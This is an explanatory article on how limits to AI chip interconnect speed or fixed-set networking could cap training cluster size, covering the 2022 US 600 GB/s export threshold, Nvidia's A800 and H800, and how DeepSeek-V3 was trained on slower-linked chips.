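# Limiting AI cluster size through the links between chips: interconnect thresholds and fixed-set networking

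## Why large training runs need fast links between chips

Limiting the links between AI chips is one way to regulate AI through its hardware. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised processors that exchange data throughout the run. Slowing or restricting this exchange might therefore limit the size of training runs while leaving single chips, or small groups of them, useful for other work. In October 2022 the US government capped the link speed of AI chips that companies could export to China without a licence, but it removed the cap a year later. Researchers have also proposed a "fixed set", a design in which a chip communicates at full speed only with a small group of chips named in advance. To judge either approach, it helps to know what data the chips exchange during training and why they need it.

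### From one chip to a cluster

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Training a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability) takes far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a practical amount of time. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a useful example because Meta published details that most developers keep private. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a working speed of about 400 trillion operations per second for each Nvidia H100 chip. At that speed, one chip would need 9.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, which together would need about 67 days of uninterrupted work.

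Faster chips do not remove the problem. Nvidia rates its newest chip, Rubin, at 35 quadrillion operations per second for training with very low-precision numbers. A single Rubin running at that theoretical peak would still need 34 years to repeat a training run from 2024, and no real run sustains the peak.

Memory is the other obstacle. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. At two bytes each, the parameters of Llama 3 405B take up 810 gigabytes, so storing them alone requires eleven chips. Training also needs memory for the gradient, a set of numbers, one for each parameter, used to adjust the model after a batch of data, and for the running records that the adjustment procedure keeps.

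So developers build clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. In practice, developers put the parts close together in large data centres, because communicating over distance reduces efficiency. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), by 2025 a frontier developer typically trained on more than 100,000 H100s.

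The chips in a cluster must exchange results throughout training. In each training step, the cluster processes a batch of data, works out the gradient and updates the parameters, and the next step starts from the updated model. Llama 3's batches held 16 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A step on 16,384 chips took about six seconds, based on the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, and the run needed roughly a million steps. The chips depend on each other so closely that the failure of one can force a restart of the whole job. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

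### Two layers of links

Data moves between the chips over two very different layers. NVLink, Nvidia's fast short-range link, connects chips within one server or rack. In the H100 generation it normally joined the eight chips of one server. In the two generations since, Blackwell and Rubin, it can join all 72 chips in a rack. The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins the servers or racks into a cluster. Nvidia now also sells equipment for a further layer that links data centres.

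Comparing the layers requires converting units, because engineers usually give NVLink speeds in gigabytes per second (GB/s) and network speeds in gigabits per second (Gb/s). A gigabyte is 8 gigabits, so a 400 Gb/s network card moves 50 GB/s. A less obvious difference is that Nvidia's advertised NVLink figures add together a link's simultaneous speeds in both directions, while the speed printed on a network card normally counts one direction only.

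Even experienced people confuse one-way link speeds with two-way totals. *ML Engineering*, an online handbook, describes an engineer who tested a server of A100 chips, the generation before the H100. The test reached 235 GB/s, only about 40 per cent of the advertised 600 GB/s (the number the US government also chose as its export threshold in 2022). A colleague pointed out that the result should be compared with the one-way speed of 300 GB/s, which made it a healthy 80 per cent or so. The same mistake can distort a comparison of the two layers. Gherghescu and colleagues (2024) list a Blackwell chip's NVLink at 14.4 terabits per second, counting both directions, and a network card at 800 Gb/s, counting only one. The like-for-like ratio is therefore 9 to 1, rather than the 18 to 1 that the listed figures suggest.

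The table converts three generations to one-way gigabytes per second for each chip.

| Chip | Chips joined by NVLink | NVLink as advertised (two-way) | NVLink one-way | Scale-out network one-way | Ratio of the one-way speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 | 900 | 450 | 50 | 9 to 1 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 72 | 1,800 | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |
| Rubin | 72 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 225 | about 7 to 1 |

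Nvidia first announced 3,600 GB/s for Rubin's NVLink and later lowered the figure. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported the change at the end of October. For the scale-out network, Nvidia's specification unusually gives a two-way number, 450 GB/s, which the table's Rubin row halves. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 terabits per second for the network card, or 200 GB/s one way.

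Real traffic moves more slowly than any of these ratings. Training often uses an operation called "all-reduce", in which every chip contributes a set of numbers and receives the sum. On H100 servers rated at 450 GB/s, *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) puts the practical maximum for this operation at about 370 GB/s, and at only about 150 GB/s for messages of a more typical size. According to the same notes, one H100 can send 450 GB/s to the other chips in its server, while all eight chips together can send 400 GB/s to the rest of the cluster.

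### How training divides the work

Developers usually combine several methods of spreading a model over many chips. The methods differ in what the chips must send and how often, and this determines which layer can carry the traffic.

Tensor parallelism puts the heaviest load on the links between chips. It splits the tables of parameters inside a layer, so that each chip computes only part of that layer's result. The chips must combine their parts before the calculation can continue, and they have little other work to do while they wait. This happens in layer after layer, on the forward pass through the model and again on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. *DataStates-LLM* (2024) calls tensor parallelism the most communication-intensive of the common methods and advises against spreading it over more chips than one server holds. Meta likewise split each layer over the eight chips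 of a server.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers instead. One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following ones, and each group passes its intermediate results to the next. Each chip communicates only with its neighbours in the chain, and only at the boundaries between stages, so the scale-out network is fast enough. The drawback is idle time, since the last stage must wait for the first results to arrive. To shorten the wait, developers split each batch into smaller pieces and feed them in one after another. With P groups in the chain, V separate stages per group and M pieces per batch, the ratio of idle time to useful work is (P − 1)/(V × M). A longer chain therefore needs more pieces to limit idle time, but a batch can be split into only so many. Meta used a chain of 16 groups.

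Eight chips per layer and 16 groups in the chain make 128 chips for one copy of Llama 3 405B. To get from there to 16,384, Meta ran 128 copies side by side. This is data parallelism: each copy works on different data, and after every step the copies combine their gradients so that all of them make the same update. The exchange is large, because the gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, but it happens only once per step and much of it can overlap with computation. In the variant that Meta used, the copies also share out the storage of gradients and other records, and the software fetches parameters before a chip needs them. Data parallelism is therefore the method that best tolerates a slow network, and Meta's engineers gave it the longest paths in the cluster. (For very long inputs they added a fourth method, context parallelism, which divides the text itself among chips.)

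That run did not need full network speed between all its chips. Meta grouped the chips in blocks of 3,072, and within a block every chip could use its full 400 Gb/s at once. Between blocks the network had a seventh of that capacity. If all the chips had sent data to other blocks at once, each would have had about 7 GB/s, against 450 GB/s inside its server. The run spanned at least six blocks, and the chips still achieved 41 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed. With half as many chips they achieved 43 per cent, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the difference to the larger run's smaller batches per copy of the model, not to the network.

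Llama 3 405B uses all its parameters for every token, but many newer models use only some of them. In a "mixture of experts", some layers consist of many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model routes each token to a few of them. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips. At each of these layers, the chips must then exchange data twice, first to send the tokens to their experts and then to return the results, and any chip may need to send data to any other. Nvidia presents this all-to-all traffic as a main reason for extending NVLink to a full rack, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran it over InfiniBand when training its V3 model, with one 400 Gb/s card per chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that this setup reached more than 40 GB/s out of a possible 50.

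Whatever the mix of methods, traffic tends to come in bursts because all the chips finish a piece of work at about the same time and then transmit together. Nvidia argues that this makes ordinary Ethernet, which was designed for traffic between users and servers, a poor fit for AI clusters.

### What leaves the group in training and in inference

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The parameters no longer change, so there are no gradients to compute and no updates to synchronize between copies of the model. A company that serves a model to millions of users can load one copy onto each group of chips and send each request to any free group, and the groups need not communicate with each other.

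During inference, traffic within a group of chips can be as demanding as in training, because a large model still has to be split by tensor or expert parallelism and users want quick answers. But the traffic into and out of the group is mostly the user's text and the model's answer, at a few bytes per token. In data-parallel training, by contrast, a group that holds one copy of Llama 3 405B has to combine 405 billion gradient values with those from other groups about every six seconds.

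This holds as long as the model fits inside the group. Eight H100s have a total of 640 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for Llama 3 405B at one byte per parameter but not at two. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes, and a model with five trillion parameters at two bytes each would take up about half of that. Some designs do spread inference beyond a rack. For models with trillions of parameters, Nvidia offers to pair its Rubin racks with separate racks of Groq processors, which presumably exchange more data with the Rubin racks than a stream of text.

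Still, the difference is large, and proposals to restrict links depend on it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a limit on cluster size could restrain high-risk training while letting inference and smaller training runs continue. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, warning that such limits could also accidentally affect other work.

### Limiting speed and limiting partners

A regulator can restrict how fast a chip communicates or which other chips it may communicate with at high speed, and these restrictions have quite different effects.

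A ceiling on link speed can lengthen each training step. If the chips must send D gigabytes per step over links of B gigabytes per second, the exchange takes D/B seconds, and any part of that time that the software cannot overlap with computation is added to the step. If a cluster computes for one second per step and then exchanges data for a quarter of a second, halving the link speed lengthens the step from 1.25 to 1.5 seconds. The owner can accept a run that takes a fifth longer, buy somewhat more than a fifth more chips (since the added chips must also communicate), or rearrange the work so that less of it depends on the slow links. All of these options cost money. But the ceiling applies to each chip separately, however many chips the cluster has, so it makes every cluster less efficient without setting a maximum size.

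A limit on how many other chips a chip can exchange data with at full speed does cap the size of the group that communicates fast. In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, a chip exchanges data at unrestricted speed with a pre-authorised number of other chips and at a drastically lower speed with any others. O'Gara and colleagues call the fast group a pod. They also describe a looser alternative, an adjustable cap, which would let a regulator raise or lower the permitted number of connected chips for a particular owner. If a pod has 64 members, the links between them can be as fast as engineers can make them, but a 65th chip gets no fast link to them, however much the owner spends. Whether the limit also caps the size of a training run depends on the speed left for traffic between pods. Data parallelism can work at a small fraction of the speed that chips use among themselves,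 as it did in Meta's cluster.

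## The 2022 US export threshold of 600 gigabytes per second

On 7 October 2022, the US government announced controls on the export of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added an entry for AI chips, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, to its list of controlled goods. From 21 October, anyone sending a chip in this entry to China needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse. The same rule applied to any server or circuit board that contained even one such chip.

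### The two conditions

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it both communicated fast and calculated fast.

The communication threshold was a total two-way transfer rate of 600 GB/s across all the chip's inputs and outputs. This total excluded traffic to and from "volatile memories", the working memory next to the processor that loses its contents without power. Without the exclusion, the threshold would have done little to distinguish between chips, since even Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, exchanges about 1,000 GB/s with its own memory.

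Exporters scored a chip's arithmetic by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handled. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Many AI chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long, so they scored the same at either length. If a chip's scores differed, the highest counted. Exporters had to use the chip's theoretical maximum speed, with every part working at once, but they could ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

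A chip needed a licence if R ≥ 600 and b × T ≥ 4,800, where R is the transfer rate in gigabytes per second, b is the bit length and T is the number of operations per second, in trillions. The table applies this rule to four Nvidia products, using the company's published specifications. Each link speed is the sum of the speeds of NVLink and PCIe, the standard connection between a graphics chip and the rest of the computer.

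| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Score | Two-way link speed (GB/s) | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 at 16 bits | 2,000 | 300 + 32 = 332 | Neither |
| A100 (2020) | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 600 + 64 = 664 | Both |
| H100 (2022) | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 900 + 128 = 1,028 | Both |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 0 + 64 = 64 | Arithmetic only |

The A100's score is only 4 per cent above the threshold. Its NVLink speed is exactly the 600 GB/s in the regulation, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The RTX 4090 has a higher score than the A100 but no NVLink, so a Chinese buyer could import it without a licence under 3A090.

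SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* lists other companies' chips that met both of the entry's conditions, including AMD's MI250X, Graphcore's Bow, Cerebras's WSE and the BR100, designed by the Chinese company Biren. The controls could apply to a Chinese design because they extended to chips that foreign factories made with certain US technology. Biren relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so the controls threatened the supply of its own product.

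Chips that did not meet the criteria for 3A090 usually fell into a lower tier, 3A991.p, which covered chips that reached either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s. That tier required a licence only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, though it was also used in the separate control on supercomputers.

### Chips that software could speed up

The communication condition applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the specified rate. An A100 sold in China with a software setting that held its links to 500 GB/s would still have needed a licence, because the links could reach 600 GB/s after reprogramming. A manufacturer that wanted to stay below the threshold therefore had to make the lower speed permanent. When Nvidia introduced the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links for the Chinese market, a spokesperson told AI Business that the chip "cannot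 be programmed to exceed" the government's test (*Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*).

The wording was harder to apply to field-programmable chips, which are sold blank for the buyer to configure. The rule named them as covered products, but one commenter objected that such chips have no inherent ability to communicate or calculate, and asked how an exporter should work out their theoretical performance.

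### An undefined transfer rate

The 2022 rule told exporters to use the highest transfer rate given in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, but it didn't explain how to add up the rates of a chip's various connections. A commenter asked for a definition of the transfer rate, with an explanation of how to calculate it over all inputs and outputs.

Biren's products show why the method of counting could matter. According to SemiAnalysis, the BR100 module contains two dies (pieces of silicon), each with 256 GB/s of links to other processors, 128 GB/s of links for a standard called CXL and 896 GB/s of links to the neighbouring die. Assuming these are two-way figures, the total is 768 GB/s if the module counts as one chip, because the connection between the dies is then internal, and 1,280 GB/s if each die counts as a chip. Both totals exceed the threshold. Biren also sold a module with only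 one die, the BR104. Its working links total 384 GB/s, well under the threshold, but the total would be 1,280 GB/s if the unused connection to a second die also counted. The BR104's arithmetic score was above 8,000, so whether it needed a licence depended only on how its links were counted.

Commenters pointed out that the industry has no consistent definition of an "operation", and the bureau agreed that the arithmetic score was ambiguous. The bit length was also open to more than one reading. The rule used the length of an operation's longest input or output, but AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. Read literally, the rule counts these operations as 32-bit, which doubles the A100's score to 9,984 and the V100's to 4,000, though the V100's is still too low to require a licence.

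The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which answered these comments a year later, replaced the arithmetic score with a more precisely defined one. The bureau said it was keeping the transfer rate parameter in the revised 3A090 and referred the commenter to new technical notes, but the revised conditions in the same document include no transfer rate.

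### Why the government chose link speed

The bureau justified the 2022 rule by what China might do with advanced computing in general. It cited military planning, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveillance of citizens. In explaining the chip controls, it did not say why it made link speed one of the conditions or why it chose 600 GB/s.

In the public briefing *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration, said that the government had limited the measures to the items of greatest concern to affect commerce as little as possible. The briefing described the controlled chips as very powerful and "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". Asked what definition of AI the rule used, Kendler replied that the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters, not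 on a definition of AI.

The best-known explanation of the link condition comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* interpreted the condition as an attempt to single out chips designed for networks in data centres and supercomputing facilities. China could still buy powerful chips for individual computers, such as game consoles. This is an analyst's inference, but it fits the RTX 4090's result. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the controls also reached high-performing gaming chips after the government dropped the link condition in October 2023, which fits the inference too.

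Officials probably chose 600 GB/s by starting from the products they wanted to stop and writing the general rule around them. Some weeks before the rule, Nvidia and AMD had announced that the government now required licences for the A100, H100, MI250 and MI250X. The thresholds of 600 GB/s and 4,800 points closely match the specifications of the A100, the less powerful of the two Nvidia chips, and are well above those of the V100.

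In *DeepSeek*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, quotes government sources who said officials had expected Chinese customers to have to fall back on the V100 (Allen, 2025). By Nvidia's figures, a buyer would need two and a half V100s to match the arithmetic speed of one A100. According to the sources, the officials knew that Nvidia could design a chip that exceeded one threshold but not the other, but they assumed that this would take the usual several years. Allen's sources are anonymous and spoke after the policy had run into trouble, so their account may be more favourable to the officials than a record from 2022 would be.

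A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a company could avoid the requirement by reducing either number. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* observes that a company could lower the link speed slightly and keep nearly the same performance in real AI work, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800.

### Why the test did not limit cluster size

3A090 did not depend on how many chips a customer bought or how the customer connected them, so it did not cover an order of 50,000 chips if each chip was below the threshold. In its reply to comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the entry concerns the performance of a single chip.

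Also, only short-range links such as NVLink reach the threshold speed. Each H100 gets 100 GB/s two-way from the scale-out network, a sixth of the threshold. Even the network connection of Nvidia's much newer Rubin chip, at 400 GB/s two-way, would be below it.

So the ceiling constrained tensor parallelism inside the server, but not the network that carries data parallelism, which developers use to add thousands more chips to a run. A buyer with slower NVLink could still connect every server to the same InfiniBand or Ethernet network as before. The bureau also told a commenter that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment, so a router or switch would not need a licence under the new computer entry even if it met the performance parameters.

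If CSIS is right about the purpose, the threshold used link speed to identify data-centre chips. Keeping those chips out of China would have limited Chinese clusters without any rule about clusters, so the lack of such a rule was not an oversight. But a ceiling on link speed keeps data-centre chips out only as long as manufacturers do not make them with slower links.

### The separate control on supercomputers

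The October 2022 package also controlled whole systems. Under section 744.23 of the export regulations, an exporter needed a licence to supply certain chips and computers if it knew they would go into a "supercomputer" in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined this as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) With racks 6.5 feet high, that volume covers 6,400 square feet of floor, including the gaps between racks.

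This control covered chips that 3A090 did not, because its product list included the lower tier, 3A991. An A100 performs up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit calculations per second, so about 5,100 chips with the same arithmetic speed would count as a supercomputer, however slow their links. About 2,400 RTX 4090s would reach the 32-bit threshold. Clusters of this size are small for frontier training. In principle, an exporter could not knowingly supply a large, densely packed AI cluster in China, even with chips that needed no licence of their own.

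The control had weaknesses as a limit on AI training. It was based on 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, whereas AI developers do most of their training with shorter numbers. It also limited how densely an owner could pack computing power, rather than the total amount. If an owner spread 10,000 chips with the A100's arithmetic speed evenly over 20,000 square feet, any 6,400 square feet would contain about 3,200 of them, or 62 petaflops. The cluster would fall outside the definition, though it would need more floor space and longer cables. The bureau clarified that the speed or type of connection was not an extra requirement. It described a typical supercomputer as having thousands of processing cores in one location, joined by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, and excluded computers connected over long distances through the internet.

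The biggest difficulty was that an exporter might know what a customer was ordering without knowing what else the customer owned or how large the computer hall was. Kendler advised exporters to ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for guidance if public information revealed a system's petaflops but not its floor space. One commenter called the definition a moving target, since an operator could start below the threshold and quietly add machines from other suppliers later. The bureau answered that it would keep naming supercomputer operators on its Entity List of restricted organisations, and that it did not expect exporters to collect statements from every computer user in China. Another commenter noted that Chinese developers could rent computing power abroad. The bureau shared this concern and was still considering how to respond.

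The bureau estimated that the new chip and computer entries would bring in 1,600 extra licence applications a year and section 744.23 only five, which suggests that it expected the chip test to account for nearly all of the controls' effect.

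## Nvidia's A800 and H800 and what the slower links cost

Nvidia responded to the export threshold by slowing NVLink without changing the speed of its chips' AI arithmetic. It offered Chinese customers the A800 in place of the A100, and later the H800 in place of the H100.

### What Nvidia changed and what it left alone

Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November 2022, a month after the US government announced the rule. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the chip "went into production in Q3". Even if that meant Nvidia's fiscal third quarter, which ended in October, production had begun within weeks of the rule. US officials had reportedly expected this to take years.

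According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, the A800 differs from the A100 only in NVLink speed, which fell from 600 to 400 GB/s. Both figures count traffic in both directions, as Nvidia's data sheet for the workstation version confirms. Nvidia said the reduction was permanent, as the rule required.

The H800 followed on 21 March 2023. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reported that the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it. Nvidia would not say how it differed from the H100, only that its 800 series complied fully with the export rules. A chip industry source in China put the transfer rate at about half the H100's, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China's export ban* (2023). In May, Reuters saw a specification sheet that gave the exact rate, 400 GB/s compared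 with the H100's 900 GB/s. DeepSeek later confirmed this in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* and added that the H800 also has slower 64-bit arithmetic. The slower arithmetic mattered little for AI training.

The table compares the server versions of the four chips. The last row is each chip's arithmetic speed divided by its one-way NVLink speed, which is the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to send one byte.

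| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, two-way (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| PCIe, two-way (GB/s) | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Total (GB/s) | 664 | 464 | 1,028 | 528 |
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Operations per byte sent over NVLink | 1,040 | 1,560 | 2,200 | 4,900 |

DeepSeek's measurements provide a check on two of the H800's figures. DeepSeek reports a training speed of 432 trillion operations per second, or 43.73 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak, so the peak must be about 988 trillion, the same as the H100's. DeepSeek's network cards moved more than 40 GB/s to and from each chip over PCIe. The A100's older version of PCIe carries only 32 GB/s each way, so the H800 must have kept the H100's faster version.

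The scale-out network, which connects servers to each other, also stayed as fast as before. A network card is a separate product that connects to the chip through PCIe, which Nvidia did not change. DeepSeek gave each H800 a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand card and says this compensates for the slower NVLink, but Meta's H100s had network connections of the same speed. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, was therefore only partly right when he told Reuters that the A800 was a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

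The last row of the table shows that the slower links handicapped the H800 more than the A800. The A800 has more NVLink speed relative to its arithmetic than an unrestricted H100, and developers outside China were soon training successfully on chips with less link speed relative to their arithmetic than the A800. The H800 has more than twice as much arithmetic per byte of link speed as the H100.

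Legal sales ended after the US government revised its rule in October 2023. Officials said the new version would restrict both chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. By then Chinese companies had been able to buy the A800 for almost a year and the H800 for about seven months, and they could keep using the chips they had. Tencent had been the first to order the H800. Deng reported in *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions* that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough chips to continue developing its Hunyuan model.

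### Estimates of the slowdown

The most widely repeated figures come from a Reuters article of May 2023, which the Taipei Times (2023) reprinted. It says that the H800 would probably take 10 to 30 per cent longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs, but neither figure was measured. Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, a start-up that helped customers train models on limited hardware, estimated the range of 10 to 30 per cent. The doubling came from an unnamed industry source who was discussing a hypothetical chip that takes twice as long. The source said the buyer would spend $20 million instead of $10 million, which Alibaba or Baidu could afford.

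The link speeds limit the slowdown. Any NVLink transfer takes 2.25 times as long at the H800's 400 GB/s as at the H100's 900 GB/s. If the NVLink connections in an H100 cluster are busy for a share b of a run, the same run on H800s takes at most 1 + 1.25b times as long, and less if software can overlap some of the extra transfer time with computation. Training therefore takes 10 per cent longer only if the links are busy for at least 8 per cent of the H100 run, 30 per cent longer only if they are busy for at least 24 per cent, and twice as long only if they are busy for at least 80 per cent. For the A800 the formula is 1 + 0.5b, so even a job that only sent data over NVLink would take at most 50 per cent longer.

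Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained with tensor parallelism, gives an idea of b in practice. Each of the model's 126 layers passes on 16,384 two-byte numbers per token. Splitting the layers over eight chips requires about four all-reduce operations per layer, two on the forward pass and two on the backward. In each, every chip sends about 57 kilobytes per token, which adds up to 29 megabytes over the whole model. This takes 78 microseconds at the H100's practical maximum of 370 GB/s. Each chip's share of the arithmetic for one token takes about 760 microseconds at Meta's working speed, so b is about 10 per cent and the H800 would lengthen the run by at most 13 per cent, from 67 days to 76. If the transfers ran at only 150 GB/s, as smaller messages do, b would be about 25 per cent and the slowdown up to 32 per cent. Rao's range looks reasonable for a developer who moved an existing H100 training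 program to the H800 unchanged.

Reuters also reported Tencent's estimate that systems with the H800 would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to 4. The estimate compares these systems with Tencent's previous equipment, so it doesn't measure the gap between the H800 and the H100, but it shows why Chinese companies wanted the chip. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, said the AI companies he spoke to regarded the handicap as small and manageable.

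The experts disagreed more about the future. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, argued that the gap between the two markets would "grow quickly over time" because training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months. Rao thought that better algorithms could get around the limit and did not expect it to become a barrier for perhaps ten years. Dally was right about the hardware. A version of Nvidia's current Rubin chip that met the 2022 threshold would lose more than four-fifths of its NVLink speed, whereas the A800 lost a third. But the growing gap in link speed will widen the gap in training time only if developers keep sending the same data over the same links, which DeepSeek did not do.

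### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and has published more about the process than most developers do. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model is a mixture of experts that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the other open models and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of the time.

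V3's training run was small for such a strong model. DeepSeek calculates that V3 needs 250 billion operations per token in training, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3 405B. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that is 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the total for Llama 3 405B. Most of the difference comes from using only a few experts per token, which would have saved just as much computation on H100s.

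The drawback of this design is the heavy traffic to and from the experts. DeepSeek had to carry that traffic over an NVLink connection that delivered about 160 GB/s in practice, out of a nominal 200 GB/s one way, and a network card rated at 50 GB/s.

### How DeepSeek fitted the model to the links

DeepSeek's biggest change was to train without tensor parallelism because, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, it is inefficient when NVLink is slow. DeepSeek instead divided the layers among 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Sixteen stages of 64 chips make 1,024, so the cluster had room for two such sets.

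But tensor parallelism also divides the memory load, so without it DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. Its software discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them during the backward pass, stored others in fewer bits, and moved a running average of the parameters to the server's ordinary memory. These savings let DeepSeek keep every layer's calculations whole on a single chip.

DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Each expert layer has 256 experts to choose from, 32 per server, and sends each token to eight of them. (One more expert handles every token.) Without the limit, those eight could be on eight different servers, and the token would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. For each token, the router adds up the scores of the two best-matching experts on every server, picks the four servers with the highest totals and chooses the eight experts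 from those. The token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then carries it to the chips that hold the chosen experts.

The cap halves the worst case, from eight servers per token to four. If the experts were scattered at random, a token's eight experts would be on 5.3 servers on average, so the typical saving would be closer to a quarter. The cap also means that a token sometimes can't be sent to an expert that suits it better.

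This part of the design limits traffic on InfiniBand, which the export rule had not restricted. NVLink was not the bottleneck. At 160 GB/s, it is 3.2 times as fast as the network card, so it can deliver a token to 3.2 experts in the time the token takes to cross InfiniBand once. A token sent to eight experts on four servers needs an average of only two deliveries per server. By that measure, NVLink's practical speed could have fallen to about 100 GB/s before it delayed the expert traffic. An H100 would have had more spare NVLink capacity, but the slower NVLink already had some.

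Even with the cap, DeepSeek estimated that expert traffic would take about as long as the computation, so chips that did one after the other would spend about half their time waiting. DeepSeek addressed this with a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which pairs a piece of data on its forward pass with another on its backward pass. While the chip computes for one piece, it sends and receives data for the other.

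DualPipe also feeds data into the pipeline from both ends, which reduces the idle time while the pipeline fills and empties. In the standard schedule, each chip is idle for (P − 1)(F + B) per step, where P is the number of stages and F and B are the times for one piece's forward and backward passes. In DualPipe, the idle time is (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W), where F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap, and W is the time for the part of the backward pass that computes the gradients of the parameters. With 16 stages, the first factor drops from 15 to 7, but the cluster has to store the parameters twice. DeepSeek measured 2.06 seconds of idle time in a step of 19.9 seconds, or about 10 per cent.

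DeepSeek also reduced traffic by sending tokens to their experts at one byte per value instead of two. It kept the returning results at two bytes because it found that this direction needed the precision, so the total volume fell by only a quarter.

Finally, DeepSeek reserved 20 of each H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, to manage this traffic. These 20 units moved data between InfiniBand and NVLink, combined the results that came back from the experts and arranged data in memory. DeepSeek wrote part of the communication code in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips, to keep it from interfering with the calculations on the other 112 units.

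### The cost in arithmetic and engineering

Twenty units are 15 per cent of the chip's 132. If DeepSeek could have used them for calculation and the main training run had sped up in proportion, it would have taken about 400,000 fewer chip-hours, worth $0.8 million at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes.

The actual loss from the slower NVLink was probably well below that. An H100 cluster would also have to move tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink and combine the experts' results. DeepSeek blames the need for 20 units on the split between the two networks and asks chipmakers for a separate communication processor, which would be useful at any NVLink speed. Memory, rather than the number of processing units, also limits the speed of some calculations, so losing 15 per cent of the units does not always reduce speed by 15 per cent.

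Overall efficiency is harder to compare. DeepSeek achieved 43.7 per cent of its chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers, while Meta achieved 41 to 43 per cent with H100s. But DeepSeek did most of its heavy calculations with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and measured against that peak its efficiency was only 22 per cent. The fairest figure lies somewhere in between. Even that figure would not isolate the effect of NVLink, because mixtures of experts are harder to run efficiently than models like Llama on any chip. Isolating it would require comparing the same model on H100s and H800s, tuned equally well for each, and DeepSeek published no such comparison.

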